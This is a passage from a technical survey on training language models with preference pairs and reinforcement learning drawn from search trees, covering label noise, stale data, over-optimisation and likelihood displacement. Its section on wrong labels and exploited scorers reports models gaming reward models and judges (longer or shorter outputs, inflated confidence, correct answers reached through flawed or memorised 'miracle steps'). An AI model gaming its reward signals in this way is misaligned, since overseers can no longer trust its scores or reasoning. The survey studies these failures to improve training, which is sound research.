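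Mixing wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs gave inconsistent results. With four-constraint training prompts, replacing some wide-gap pairs with narrower ones raised the IFEval score from 78.5 to 80.0 and the six-constraint score from 14.9 to 15.9. With five-constraint prompts, some mixtures lowered the scores on all four tests. A mixture probably does little harm, but these results are not a strong reason to use one.

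Training on harder prompts did not produce better models, even for hard tests. When sibling answers differed by two constraints, training on four-constraint prompts gave a score of 15.7 on the six-constraint test, while training on six-constraint prompts gave 12.8. When the answers differed by three constraints, the two scores were within 0.1 of each other. Difficulty may not fully explain the lower score of 12.8, because the sibling answers to the harder prompts also differed on a smaller share of the constraints (two of six rather than two of four).

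### Single turns against whole dialogues

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, trained models on games played in conversation, such as Taboo, where one player describes a word without using certain others. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on games that various models had won. They then applied DPO to one of two sets of pairs:

- A dialogue pair matches a won game with a failed game from the same starting position. There were 10,123 of these.
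- A turn pair matches one turn of a won game with an alternative turn after the same history. There were 87,626 of these.

They also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each score below is the percentage of games in which the model followed the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play.

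| Training | 8B, familiar games | 8B, new games | 70B, familiar games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuning on won games | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Then DPO on dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Then DPO on turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| GRPO alone | 24.9 | 33.9 | not run | not run |

The model trained on turn pairs scored 1 to 5 points higher in every column than the one trained on dialogue pairs, but both did worse than the model that was only fine-tuned. There were also more than eight times as many turn pairs as dialogue pairs, so the unit of comparison was not the only difference between the two sets.

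Turn pairs and dialogue pairs seem to have taught the models different things. On familiar games, the 70-billion-parameter model finished 68% of games by the rules after training on turn pairs, compared with 52% after dialogue pairs. Its quality of play in those games was lower after turn pairs, at 57 compared with 70. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Part of the difference in quality may be a selection effect, since a model that breaks the rules in hard games is graded mainly on easy ones.

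The labels are a likely weakness because Horst and colleagues assume that every turn in a won game was good, which they acknowledge can be wrong when players correct earlier misunderstandings. The search-based methods avoid this assumption by running rollouts from the alternatives. The games also came from many different models, so the rejected turns may not be mistakes the trained model would make.

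### Whether old trees will do

A designer who has built a set of search trees would want to keep using them as the policy changes. Xie and colleagues' two theorems about sampling from a fixed source and from the latest policy are relevant to such reuse, and the proofs show how far the theorems can be trusted.

The case against fixed data starts from a property of the loss. DPO's loss on a pair reaches zero when the rejected response has zero probability, however improbable the preferred one is. A bad response that never appears in the data can therefore stay likely. Each round draws two responses, so a response that the source produces with probability at most $\epsilon$ stays out of $M$ rounds with probability at least

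$$(1-2\epsilon)^M \ge 1 - 2\epsilon M.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the chance of missing it for 100 rounds is at least 80%. By 500 rounds, the simpler bound on the right has fallen to zero, so it no longer guarantees anything. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy with zero loss exists. Training won't necessarily reach that policy, because updates to a neural network generalise, and making one mistake less likely may do the same for similar mistakes that aren't in the data.

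With fresh samples, the proof works by elimination: each round reduces the losing response's probability to zero, so the policy never produces it again, and after $n$ rounds no bad responses are left. This requires error-free labels and exactly zero loss on every past pair. The softened labels in MCTS-DPO make zero loss impossible. In practice, $n$ would also be the number of all possible wrong solutions, which is far larger than any feasible number of rounds.

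Xie and colleagues also describe how training on freshly sampled pairs can repeatedly reverse earlier updates. One round might compare siblings A and B and lower B's probability, and a later round might compare B and C and raise it again. If neither update goes far enough, the model keeps generating B. Their validation scores did rise and then dip during training, and they recommend several passes over each batch of pairs before sampling the next.

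Their experiments give more practical guidance. The offline version takes all its trees from the initial policy, and the other two versions sample from the latest policy. All results are for Mistral-7B, without reference solutions as training steps:

| Pairs | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
| Step pairs from old trees | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
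| Whole solutions, freshly sampled | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Step pairs from fresh trees | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |

Old trees were almost as good as fresh ones for mathematics, but clearly worse on ARC-C and CommonsenseQA. Xie and colleagues attribute the small difference in mathematics to the initial policy, which they had already fine-tuned on similar problems. On the commonsense questions the policy improved much more, so trees from its early version soon contained mistakes it no longer made. The run with old trees on these questions also used only 19% of the training data, compared with 48% for fresh trees. Xie and colleagues usually stop training when performance levels off, so old trees may have stopped producing improvements sooner, but the comparison does not hold the amount of data fixed.

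The table also compares training on sibling steps with training on whole solutions, using similar compute. Models trained on sibling steps scored about a point higher on three tests and 11.7 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but slightly lower on MATH. The advantage is usually small, as it is in instruction following.

### Reinforcement learning with siblings

Much recent work on search trees uses reinforcement learning, which avoids stale data by sampling new attempts for every update. It gives every sibling an advantage instead of choosing a winner and a loser. The advantage is a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that sibling's probability.

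He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, compute this number for agents that work in restorable environments like those of Davinci-Tool. The policy first attempts the task once. The program then returns to the steps where the policy was least certain, samples alternative actions and runs each to the end. If $K$ siblings finish with rewards $G_1, \dots, G_K$, the advantage of sibling $k$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

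$$\hat A_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} G_j.$$

If A, B and C finish with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, their advantages are 0.55, 0.10 and −0.65. Training makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely and C less likely.

Comparing siblings reduces noise because they share the same beginning up to the fork. Suppose that half of all beginnings lead to a state where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half to a state where it succeeds 10% of the time. The reward of a complete attempt then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the beginning and 0.09 from what follows. With four attempts, the advantage has a variance of 0.33 if the attempts are independent and 0.12 if they are siblings from one of those states. He et al. prove that, in general, using $K$ siblings instead of $K$ independent attempts reduces the variance of the advantage by $K/(K-1)$ times the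 variance due to the beginning.

This leaves the beginning without a useful signal, as in pairwise training. He et al. pass part of each fork's advantage back to earlier steps, but the advantages at a fork average to zero regardless of the steps before it. The credit passed back therefore adds noise and cannot be used to tell whether the earlier steps were good. Those steps need their own forks to get a useful signal.

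With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and the same number of completed attempts per task, the method beat GRPO and a similar algorithm by 3.6 to 6.1 points on online shopping, simulated housework and software repair. It also reached the best baseline's final score with 38% fewer updates.

### The link between group advantages and DPO

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that comparing attempts within a tree is a form of step-level preference learning. Their method, Tree-GRPO, trains agents that answer questions with a search engine. It generates several complete attempts per question, then picks random steps in each and generates new continuations from them. A new branch requires generating only half an attempt on average, so the amount of generation needed for four separate attempts yields six finished ones.

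The argument assumes that only two things can follow a node: a winning continuation with reward 1 or a losing one with reward 0, with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ that add up to 1. The average reward is then $p_w$, so a win has an advantage of $1 - p_w = p_l$ and a loss has an advantage of $-p_w$. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the within-tree gradient

$$p_w\,p_l\,\big[\nabla\log p_w - \nabla\log p_l\big].$$

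For DPO, Ji and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and leave out the reference policy. Its gradient, in the direction that improves the policy, is then

$$p_l\,\big[\nabla\log p_w - \nabla\log p_l\big].$$

Only the weight in front of the bracket differs. The last column below includes division of the advantages by their standard deviation, which Tree-GRPO performs but the derivation omits.

| Chance of winning | Weight in DPO | Within-tree weight | Within-tree weight after division |
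|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The shared structure is only a weak link between the two objectives, because any objective that increases with the chance of winning $p_w$ has a gradient of this form. Since $p_l = 1 - p_w$, the bracket equals $\nabla p_w/(p_w p_l)$. The within-tree gradient is therefore $\nabla p_w$, and the DPO gradient is $\nabla \log p_w$.

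The assumption also leaves out an important difference between the two methods. A language model has countless winning continuations, but a DPO pair contains only one, so the DPO loss depends on the probability of that text, not on the overall chance of winning. Once the reference policy is restored, every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether the policy wins from that node 10% or 90% of the time. The derivation explains why the two methods push the model in similar directions, but it does not show that they would produce the same model.

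The second part of Tree-GRPO's full advantage compares attempts across all the trees for a question. This comparison isn't possible with a sibling pair, because both siblings come from the same tree. Suppose one tree has two successes and a failure, and another has three failures. Within the first tree, the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. They add up to zero, so if the attempts have equal lengths, their shared beginning gets no net update. Across both trees, each success has an advantage of 1.41 and each failure −0.71. These add up to 2.12 for the first tree and −2.12 for the second, so training reinforces the beginning of the first tree and discourages that of the second.

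### Results at equal budgets

Ji and colleagues compared trees against separate attempts for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on questions that need several searches. The budget counts the resources used by complete attempts per question, and the last column gives the best tree shape they report in their main comparison for that budget.

| Budget | Separate attempts | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
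| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Trees with a budget of 4 beat separate attempts with a budget of 16. At a budget of 4, the advantage was 1.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On questions that usually need only one search, the 3-billion-parameter model gained just 0.5 to 3.2 points, because such short attempts leave little room to branch.

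A tree provides both more attempts within the same budget and comparisons between siblings. With a budget of 4, using only the comparison across trees scored 33.8, so the extra attempts account for about 2 of the 5 points gained. Adding the within-tree comparison contributed the other 3, though much of that came from the small Bamboogle set. Excluding Bamboogle, the extra attempts added 2.6 points and the within-tree comparison added 1.8.

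Training with the within-tree comparison alone collapsed at this budget because each tree had only three attempts, too few for a reliable average. With seven attempts per tree, it scored 34.6, still below the 36.4 of both parts together. When Ji and colleagues let branches begin at any token instead of between complete steps, the score fell to 22.2, well below that of separate attempts.

### What pairs lose and what they save

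A pair records that one sibling beat another, but not how common success was. Suppose ten siblings run to the end and nine succeed. The leave-one-out formula gives each success an advantage of 0.11 and the failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −0.11. Training with these advantages concentrates on the rarer outcome, whereas a binary pair of one success and one failure is the same in both cases. Group advantages also use the middle siblings, such as B, and the size of each difference in reward. Soft labels recover the size of the difference within a pair, and training on all the pairs recovers the middle siblings. If every sibling has the same reward, the model learns nothing from the fork with either approach.

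None of these comparisons trains DPO and a group method on the same trees. The baselines in Tree-GRPO and in He and colleagues' work are other reinforcement-learning methods. In *PLAYPEN*, GRPO did better than DPO on new games, but the DPO pairs came from other models' play and GRPO used no trees. It remains unclear how much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from fresh samples and how much comes from the loss.

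Training on existing pairs takes much less compute than running Tree-GRPO, which generates new attempts during training. A standard Tree-GRPO run makes 180 updates with 512 questions each and a budget of four attempts per question, or about 369,000 complete attempts in all. Changing the learning rate or the loss requires new attempts, whereas stored pairs can be reused to test several values of $\beta$ or several losses. This difference can determine which models it is feasible to train. Horst and colleagues ran DPO on their 70-billion-parameter model but did not have the resources to run GRPO. Stored pairs also allow a slower search. Ji and colleagues chose random branching partly because Monte Carlo tree search runs sequentially and leaves parallel hardware idle, but this delay matters less when the search runs only once.

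## Wrong labels and exploited scorers

If a pairing rule takes the best and worst of several siblings, it will produce a preference even when all of them are equally good. Suppose a parent has four children, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and the search scores each child with eight rollouts. Sampling error then gives every score a standard error of 0.18. In four draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest averages 1.03 and the smallest −1.03, so the expected gap between the best and worst child is about

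$$2.06 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} = 2.06 \times 0.177 \approx 0.36.$$

Using an exact count of successes instead of the normal approximation also gives 0.36. All four children tie only 1% of the time, so almost every such parent yields a pair. The gap is 0.5 or more at 29% of these parents.

The correct label for this pair is 0.5, but plain DPO uses 1. Soft targets also treat the preference as strong. With $\gamma = 7$, the value in the debate experiment, a gap of 0.36 gives a label of 0.93, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the best shift is 5.0. The real gap between A and B in the example of summing 1 to 100 is only 0.3, so a graded loss would push harder on the invented preference than on the real one.

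Errors of this kind have no consistent direction, because each of the four children is equally likely to be ranked first. Over many problems the updates partly cancel, and the main harms are wasted training and some memorised chance rankings. A scorer that overrates long steps does more damage because its errors favour long steps in every tree.

### Measuring the pair again

More rollouts reduce the gap slowly. The search would need about 106 rollouts per child, or 424 at a single parent, to bring it down to 0.1. It takes fewer rollouts to choose the pair first, run fresh rollouts from those two children and base the label only on the new results. Running eight from each child adds 16 rollouts to the original 32, and the expected new gap is zero if the two children are equally good.

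The designer then has to accept new results that reverse the original order, because keeping only the pairs whose new gap agrees with the old one brings the bias back. About 40% of pairs with two equally good members would pass that test by chance, and their new gaps would average 0.24.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average of its siblings. It multiplies the score's distance from that average by

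$$\frac{v}{v + p(1-p)/n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the siblings' true success rates and $n$ is the number of rollouts. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is 0.24, and a gap of 0.36 shrinks to 0.09. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the factor is about 0.74 and the gap stays at 0.27. A designer can estimate $v$ by measuring the spread of sibling scores over many parents and subtracting the spread that sampling error alone would produce. When all siblings have the same number of rollouts, shrinkage never changes their order. It therefore helps a graded loss and does nothing for a binary label.

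Requiring a minimum score gap can also screen out noise, but the threshold must be higher when the pair is chosen as the best and worst of several siblings. Two equally good siblings chosen in advance differ by more than 0.49 about 5% of the time. For the best and worst of four equally good siblings, the threshold with the same 5% rate is 0.64. In the running example, only A over C, with a gap of 0.8, would pass. With 32 rollouts per child, the threshold falls to 0.32, and B over C would pass too.

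### Siblings with different histories

A search can also make siblings unequal before it scores them. In *SIPO*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in agents that answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. They train the agents by reinforcement learning on trees rather than with DPO, but they compare siblings in the same way.

In the baseline used by Fu and colleagues, each tree starts with ten complete attempts. In each of two rounds, the program picks six existing steps and samples one new sibling of each from its parent. It favours steps whose own text was improbable under the policy, since these may mark points of uncertainty. The picked step, which they call the incumbent, was therefore selected based on its own text, while the new sibling is an ordinary sample.

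Early in training, the average advantage of incumbents was 0.076 lower than that of their fresh siblings, with a 95% interval from 0.056 to 0.096. Two fresh siblings of the same parent differed by 0.001, with an interval that included zero. Improbable steps evidently did worse than ordinary ones, so the fresh sibling would be the preferred step in most pairs that matched it with an incumbent.

SIPO estimates the size of this effect from the incumbent's rank. Let $z$ be a candidate's selection score, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the expected outcome changes by $a$ for each unit of $z$. The candidate ranked $r$ out of $n$ should then differ from a fresh sample by

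$$a\,h(r,n), \qquad h(r,n) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-r+0.625}{n+0.25}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. SIPO subtracts this amount from the incumbent's value. It estimates $a$ from the previous batch, using every candidate and not just the selected ones, because selection would distort the estimate too.

Suppose $a$ is −0.05 and there are 25 candidates. For the top-ranked one, $h$ is 1.96, so the correction raises its value by 0.098. For the sixth, $h$ is 0.76 and the correction is 0.038.

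Fu and colleagues checked the formula on 1,536 pairs from 256 trees. Incumbents fell short by 0.078 on average, compared with the predicted 0.105. The formula correctly predicted that the shortfall would be largest for the top-ranked candidates, but it overcorrected in trees with 21 to 30 candidates. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that need several searches, the correction alone raised accuracy from 43.0% to 43.4%. Adding it to two other changes, one of which draws two fresh siblings at each chosen parent, raised accuracy from 44.8% to 46.6%. Each accuracy figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

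The case for the correction is stronger when the tree passes credit back to earlier steps than when it compares two siblings. If improbable text leads to more failures, the incumbent is the worse step, and a preference pair that ranks it below its fresh sibling is right. But one of the parent's two sampled continuations is there because it was unusual, so the parent's value, which is their average, understates how well the policy would normally do from that point.

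Monte Carlo tree search tends to have the opposite bias, because it returns to steps that have scored well, and some of them scored well by luck.

### Good steps labelled as bad

A search discards most of the steps it generates, including some that would have led to a correct answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often discarding such steps makes a search fail. They used 7-billion-parameter models to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH with a beam search guided by a trained scorer. They counted a partial solution as still valid if at least one of 4 or 16 rollouts from it reached a correct answer.

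In 77–89% of failed searches guided by a value model, depending on the model and the problems, the search had generated valid partial solutions and then discarded all of them at some step. Larger searches did not fix this. On the hardest MATH problems, the search found a correct solution 7 percentage points more often than plain sampling when each produced one solution, but 24 points less often when each produced 32.

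Yu and colleagues count a step as valid if at least one of 16 rollouts from it succeeds. Even a weak step often passes this test, so some of the discarded steps were probably poor. Yu and colleagues also did not train on the discarded steps, but CPO would. Because CPO needs no reference answers, a failed search would make it train the model to prefer a step on the wrong path to any valid sibling.

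The final check can also produce false negatives. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes matching answers against a reference as brittle, since a model may solve a problem but write the answer in a different format. If one sibling's rollouts tend to end in "1/2" and the other's in "0.5", a crude checker can assign the siblings different utilities because of notation alone.

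Such labels can narrow the range of solutions that the policy produces. If A and B both lead to correct answers but only A is on the selected path, plain DPO keeps lowering B's probability relative to A's, although the ideal policy in the running example would choose B 35% of the time. This narrowing matters most when a model gets several attempts. Suppose one approach solves 60% of problems, another solves 50%, and their successes are independent. A policy that tries both solves 80% of the problems, while one that uses only the first solves 60%.

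There is little direct evidence for this effect in tree-trained models. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can make a model's output overlong, repetitive and less diverse, but traces this to growing redundancy among the network's neurons, not to mislabelled pairs. In the SIPO experiments, the full method ended with higher policy entropy than four of its five rivals, meaning that its policy spread its choices more widely. This would make sense if the correction made training penalise unusual steps less, but again there was only one run per method.

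### Right answers from wrong steps

The opposite error is rewarding a flawed step because the final answer is correct. In mathematics, this happens when the rollout later corrects the mistake, when two mistakes cancel, or when the model can produce the answer without relying on that step.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares rollout labels with human judgements of the same steps. Hard rollout labels agreed with the human ones only 61–67% of the time, and larger models did not give better labels. A judge model then searched the successful rollouts for ones that explicitly corrected the step under evaluation. Counting those as failures raised agreement to 67–71%. Training step scorers on the revised labels had a larger effect, raising their average score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error, from 30.4 to 44.3.

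Zhang and colleagues sampled correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had people check the reasoning. The share with a faulty step rose with difficulty, from grade-school to olympiad problems. Scorers often miss these faults. On solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, a scorer trained on a public set of rollout labels identified the error 4% of the time, and one trained on human labels did so 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own scorer of the same size reached 54%.

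Training a model to reach correct answers does not necessarily remove flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to examine correct solutions from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

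*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning into six types. One type generalises from a few cases without a proof. Another is numerical coincidence, as when a model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In a "miracle step", the correct result suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

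Many miracle steps probably come from memorized answers. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and took its 64 most probable answers from a beam search. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They also tested leading models from 2025 on 32 questions that their own small model had solved only by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were chosen for being prone to the problem, so the rates don't apply to mathematics in general.

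The sum of 1 to 100 is a good candidate for a miracle step because 5050 is a famous answer. Suppose half of the rollouts that would otherwise fail write 5050 from memory. The utilities of A, B and C would rise from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.55. C would succeed more than half the time, and every utility gap would halve. The order would stay the same in this case because recall corrects the same fraction of failing rollouts in all three branches.

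Some designers therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer. In FastMCTS, Li and colleagues use a language model to verify the intermediate steps and exclude solutions that reached the answer by guessing, for example on multiple-choice questions. Mang and colleagues score each solution against a rubric written for that problem. When they used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model found at least one soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts per problem for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% when the reward was based on the answer alone.

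### How search and training amplify a scorer's mistakes

Sampling again exposes bad luck, but it does not expose a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Write each sibling's score as its true quality plus an error. If quality and error vary independently across siblings, with variances $q^2$ and $e^2$, then under a normal model an average share of

$$\frac{e^2}{q^2+e^2}$$

of the winner's lead is error. A wider search makes the absolute error larger. Among four siblings of equal quality, the winner's score is too high by about one standard deviation of the error. Among 64, it is too high by about 2.3.

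The search then gives the overrated branch more visits, the pairing rule marks it as preferred, and the loss raises its probability. In the next round the policy proposes more such steps, so the search can pick even more extreme examples. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

Self-evaluation is especially vulnerable to this loop because the same model writes and scores each step. An error that makes the model likely to write a wrong step can also make it score that step as correct. MCTS-DPO reduces this risk by including the reference answer in the evaluation prompt. Without it, the model's confidence scores were no better than chance. A separate judge makes different mistakes, but the policy can learn to exploit those too, as the consultants in the debate experiment did.

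The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes length as the most common target of exploitation and notes that step length can distort the scores of single steps as well as whole answers. It also warns that rewarding careful reasoning can produce repeated thoughts and pointless self-correction. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels based on model size, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer text.

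A judge can also favour short text. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write Chinese essays that sound less machine-written. Before labelling any training data, the judge model scored 16 out of 16 on a qualifying test of pairs with known answers. It then judged every training pair in both orders, and Qian kept only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. The prompts asked for about 300 characters.

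| Training | Pairs | Median length in characters | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 | – |
| DPO | 89 | 151 | 83% |
| DPO with more data and more steps | 240 | 75 | not tested |
| DPO on pairs of nearly equal length | 90 | 121 | not tested |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 | not tested |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 | 77% |

In 68% of the agreed pairs, the preferred essay was shorter, and with enough training the model learned that shorter was better. Restricting the data to pairs whose essays differed in length by no more than 30 characters did not prevent this. According to Qian, a conversational style tends to be brief, so the model still learned brevity along with the style.

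The successful remedy was a supervised term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred essays. At a weight of 0.3, the model lost the style that DPO was meant to teach. At 0.1, the model kept the style and the collapse stopped, but its essays were barely longer than those from the first run, and the judge rated the two models about equal. The win rates come from only 24 comparisons, scored by the same judge that supplied the labels.

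The entrance test did not detect the bias because it measured whether a judge can tell human writing from machine writing. A judge that can do this may still favour the shorter of two machine-written essays.

Penalising the exploited feature may only lead the model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens from the reward model's score. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy occurred without the penalty, so the reward model alone did not cause them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

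Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the true quality of those answers is known. This is because the corrected reward leads the policy to write new kinds of answers that the fixed set doesn't cover. A designer who adjusts a scorer for search trees therefore has to train or search with it and then inspect the output, including features that the adjustment did not target.

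### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation means that a policy keeps improving by the measure it trains on while its real quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss with seven values of $\beta$. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its win rate rose and then fell. They fitted the curve

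$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the win rate as judged by GPT-4, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the setting. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines beyond it. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the hump is better established than the formula.

When $\beta$ was small, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model over-optimised less than the smallest, and IPO over-optimised less than DPO, which is consistent with IPO's finite target. DPO's loss and the share of pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly are the usual training measures, but neither was closely related to the win rate. A length penalty changed the pattern but did not remove the decline.

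These models are old, but later work found the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), several DPO-type methods with $\beta = 0.01$ peaked after training on 30–40% of the data, then declined. A version with importance sampling, which reweights stored examples to resemble samples from the current policy, avoided the decline and stayed closer to the reference model.

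None of these experiments used search trees, where sibling pairs remove some irrelevant differences and a program may check the outcome. Their results are still a reason to test saved checkpoints on fresh problems during training, using a different measure from the one that produced the labels.

### What checks and judges catch

An executable check prevents many exploits, because a solution cannot pass it by being longer or sounding more confident. Outside settings like Lean, however, the check usually runs only at the end, so it does not catch flawed steps in solutions that reach correct answers.

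A judge can cover part of this gap, particularly if it has to agree with the rollouts. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the rollout labels placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. A step scorer trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The two sources disagreed on the other 60% or so, which means at least one of them was often wrong. Filtering by agreement also doesn't remove mistakes that both sources share.

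### When grades help and when they hurt

Graded labels help against random errors, because these errors reverse narrow gaps more often than wide ones, and narrow gaps get labels closer to 0.5. If one of two siblings wins by one rollout out of eight, its soft label is 0.71 with $\gamma = 7$ and 0.53 with $\gamma = 1$, so a reversed label does less harm than under plain DPO.

Studies of step scorers suggest that the value of graded labels depends on where the uncertainty lies. In *SCAN*, Ding and colleagues found that rollout labels usually place the first error close to the true one, but often slightly too late. They therefore use graded labels only for the two steps before the apparent error and treat earlier steps as correct. Together with the rescaling for model ability, this raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. Zhang and colleagues found that binary labels did better than graded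 ones on filtered data, but saw no clear difference on unfiltered data. One of their objections to graded labels is that a correct step loses credit whenever the model fails later. This objection is weaker when choosing between sibling branches, because the label should partly measure the chance of finishing.

Graded labels do worse than binary ones when systematic errors create wide score gaps. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the score of any long step, and the preferred step in each of two pairs is truly better by 0.2. If only one pair has a long step, and it is the preferred one, that pair's measured gap is 0.6. Plain DPO treats the two pairs alike, but with soft targets the shift from the reference model that minimises the loss is three times as large for the inflated pair, so training emphasises length over quality. Binary labels don't remove the bias, because length would still decide the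 winner between two equally good steps.

Graded rewards have had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports that having a judge model give partial credit for preliminary steps worked less well than a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The final experiments used the binary reward.

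FAPO's graded reward beat the binary one at nearly every checkpoint on two mathematics competitions and a science test. It gives 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with a flaw and −1 for a wrong answer. Flawed successes therefore count in the model's favor early in training, when it can produce little else, and against it once sound solutions are common. The judge can only reduce a reward that the answer check has already granted, so a wrong solution gains nothing from a favorable judgment. A search tree could work the same way, with the program deciding which branches succeeded and the judge grading only the successful ones.

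## When the preferred branch also loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both branches become less likely, if the rejected branch loses more. The lost probability then goes to other continuations. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves.

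The preferred branch can also lose probability in the example with three sibling branches for the sum of 1 to 100. Suppose DPO trains on the pair A over C with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss on A over C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Ideal | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Displaced | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

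The last two policies have the same loss because the ratio of A's probability to C's has risen about fivefold in both. In the displaced policy, A's probability has halved, but this does little harm because most of the probability went to B, which also works.

The pair A over B is more dangerous. If training moves A from 0.2 to 0.1 and B from 0.3 to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.46, but C's probability rises to 0.85 and the average utility halves to 0.21. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the continuations that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where few answers are correct.

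*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### Training "No" over "Never"

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to small models, large datasets or long answers. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

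| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No (other spellings), Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure (other spellings), Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes (other spellings) |

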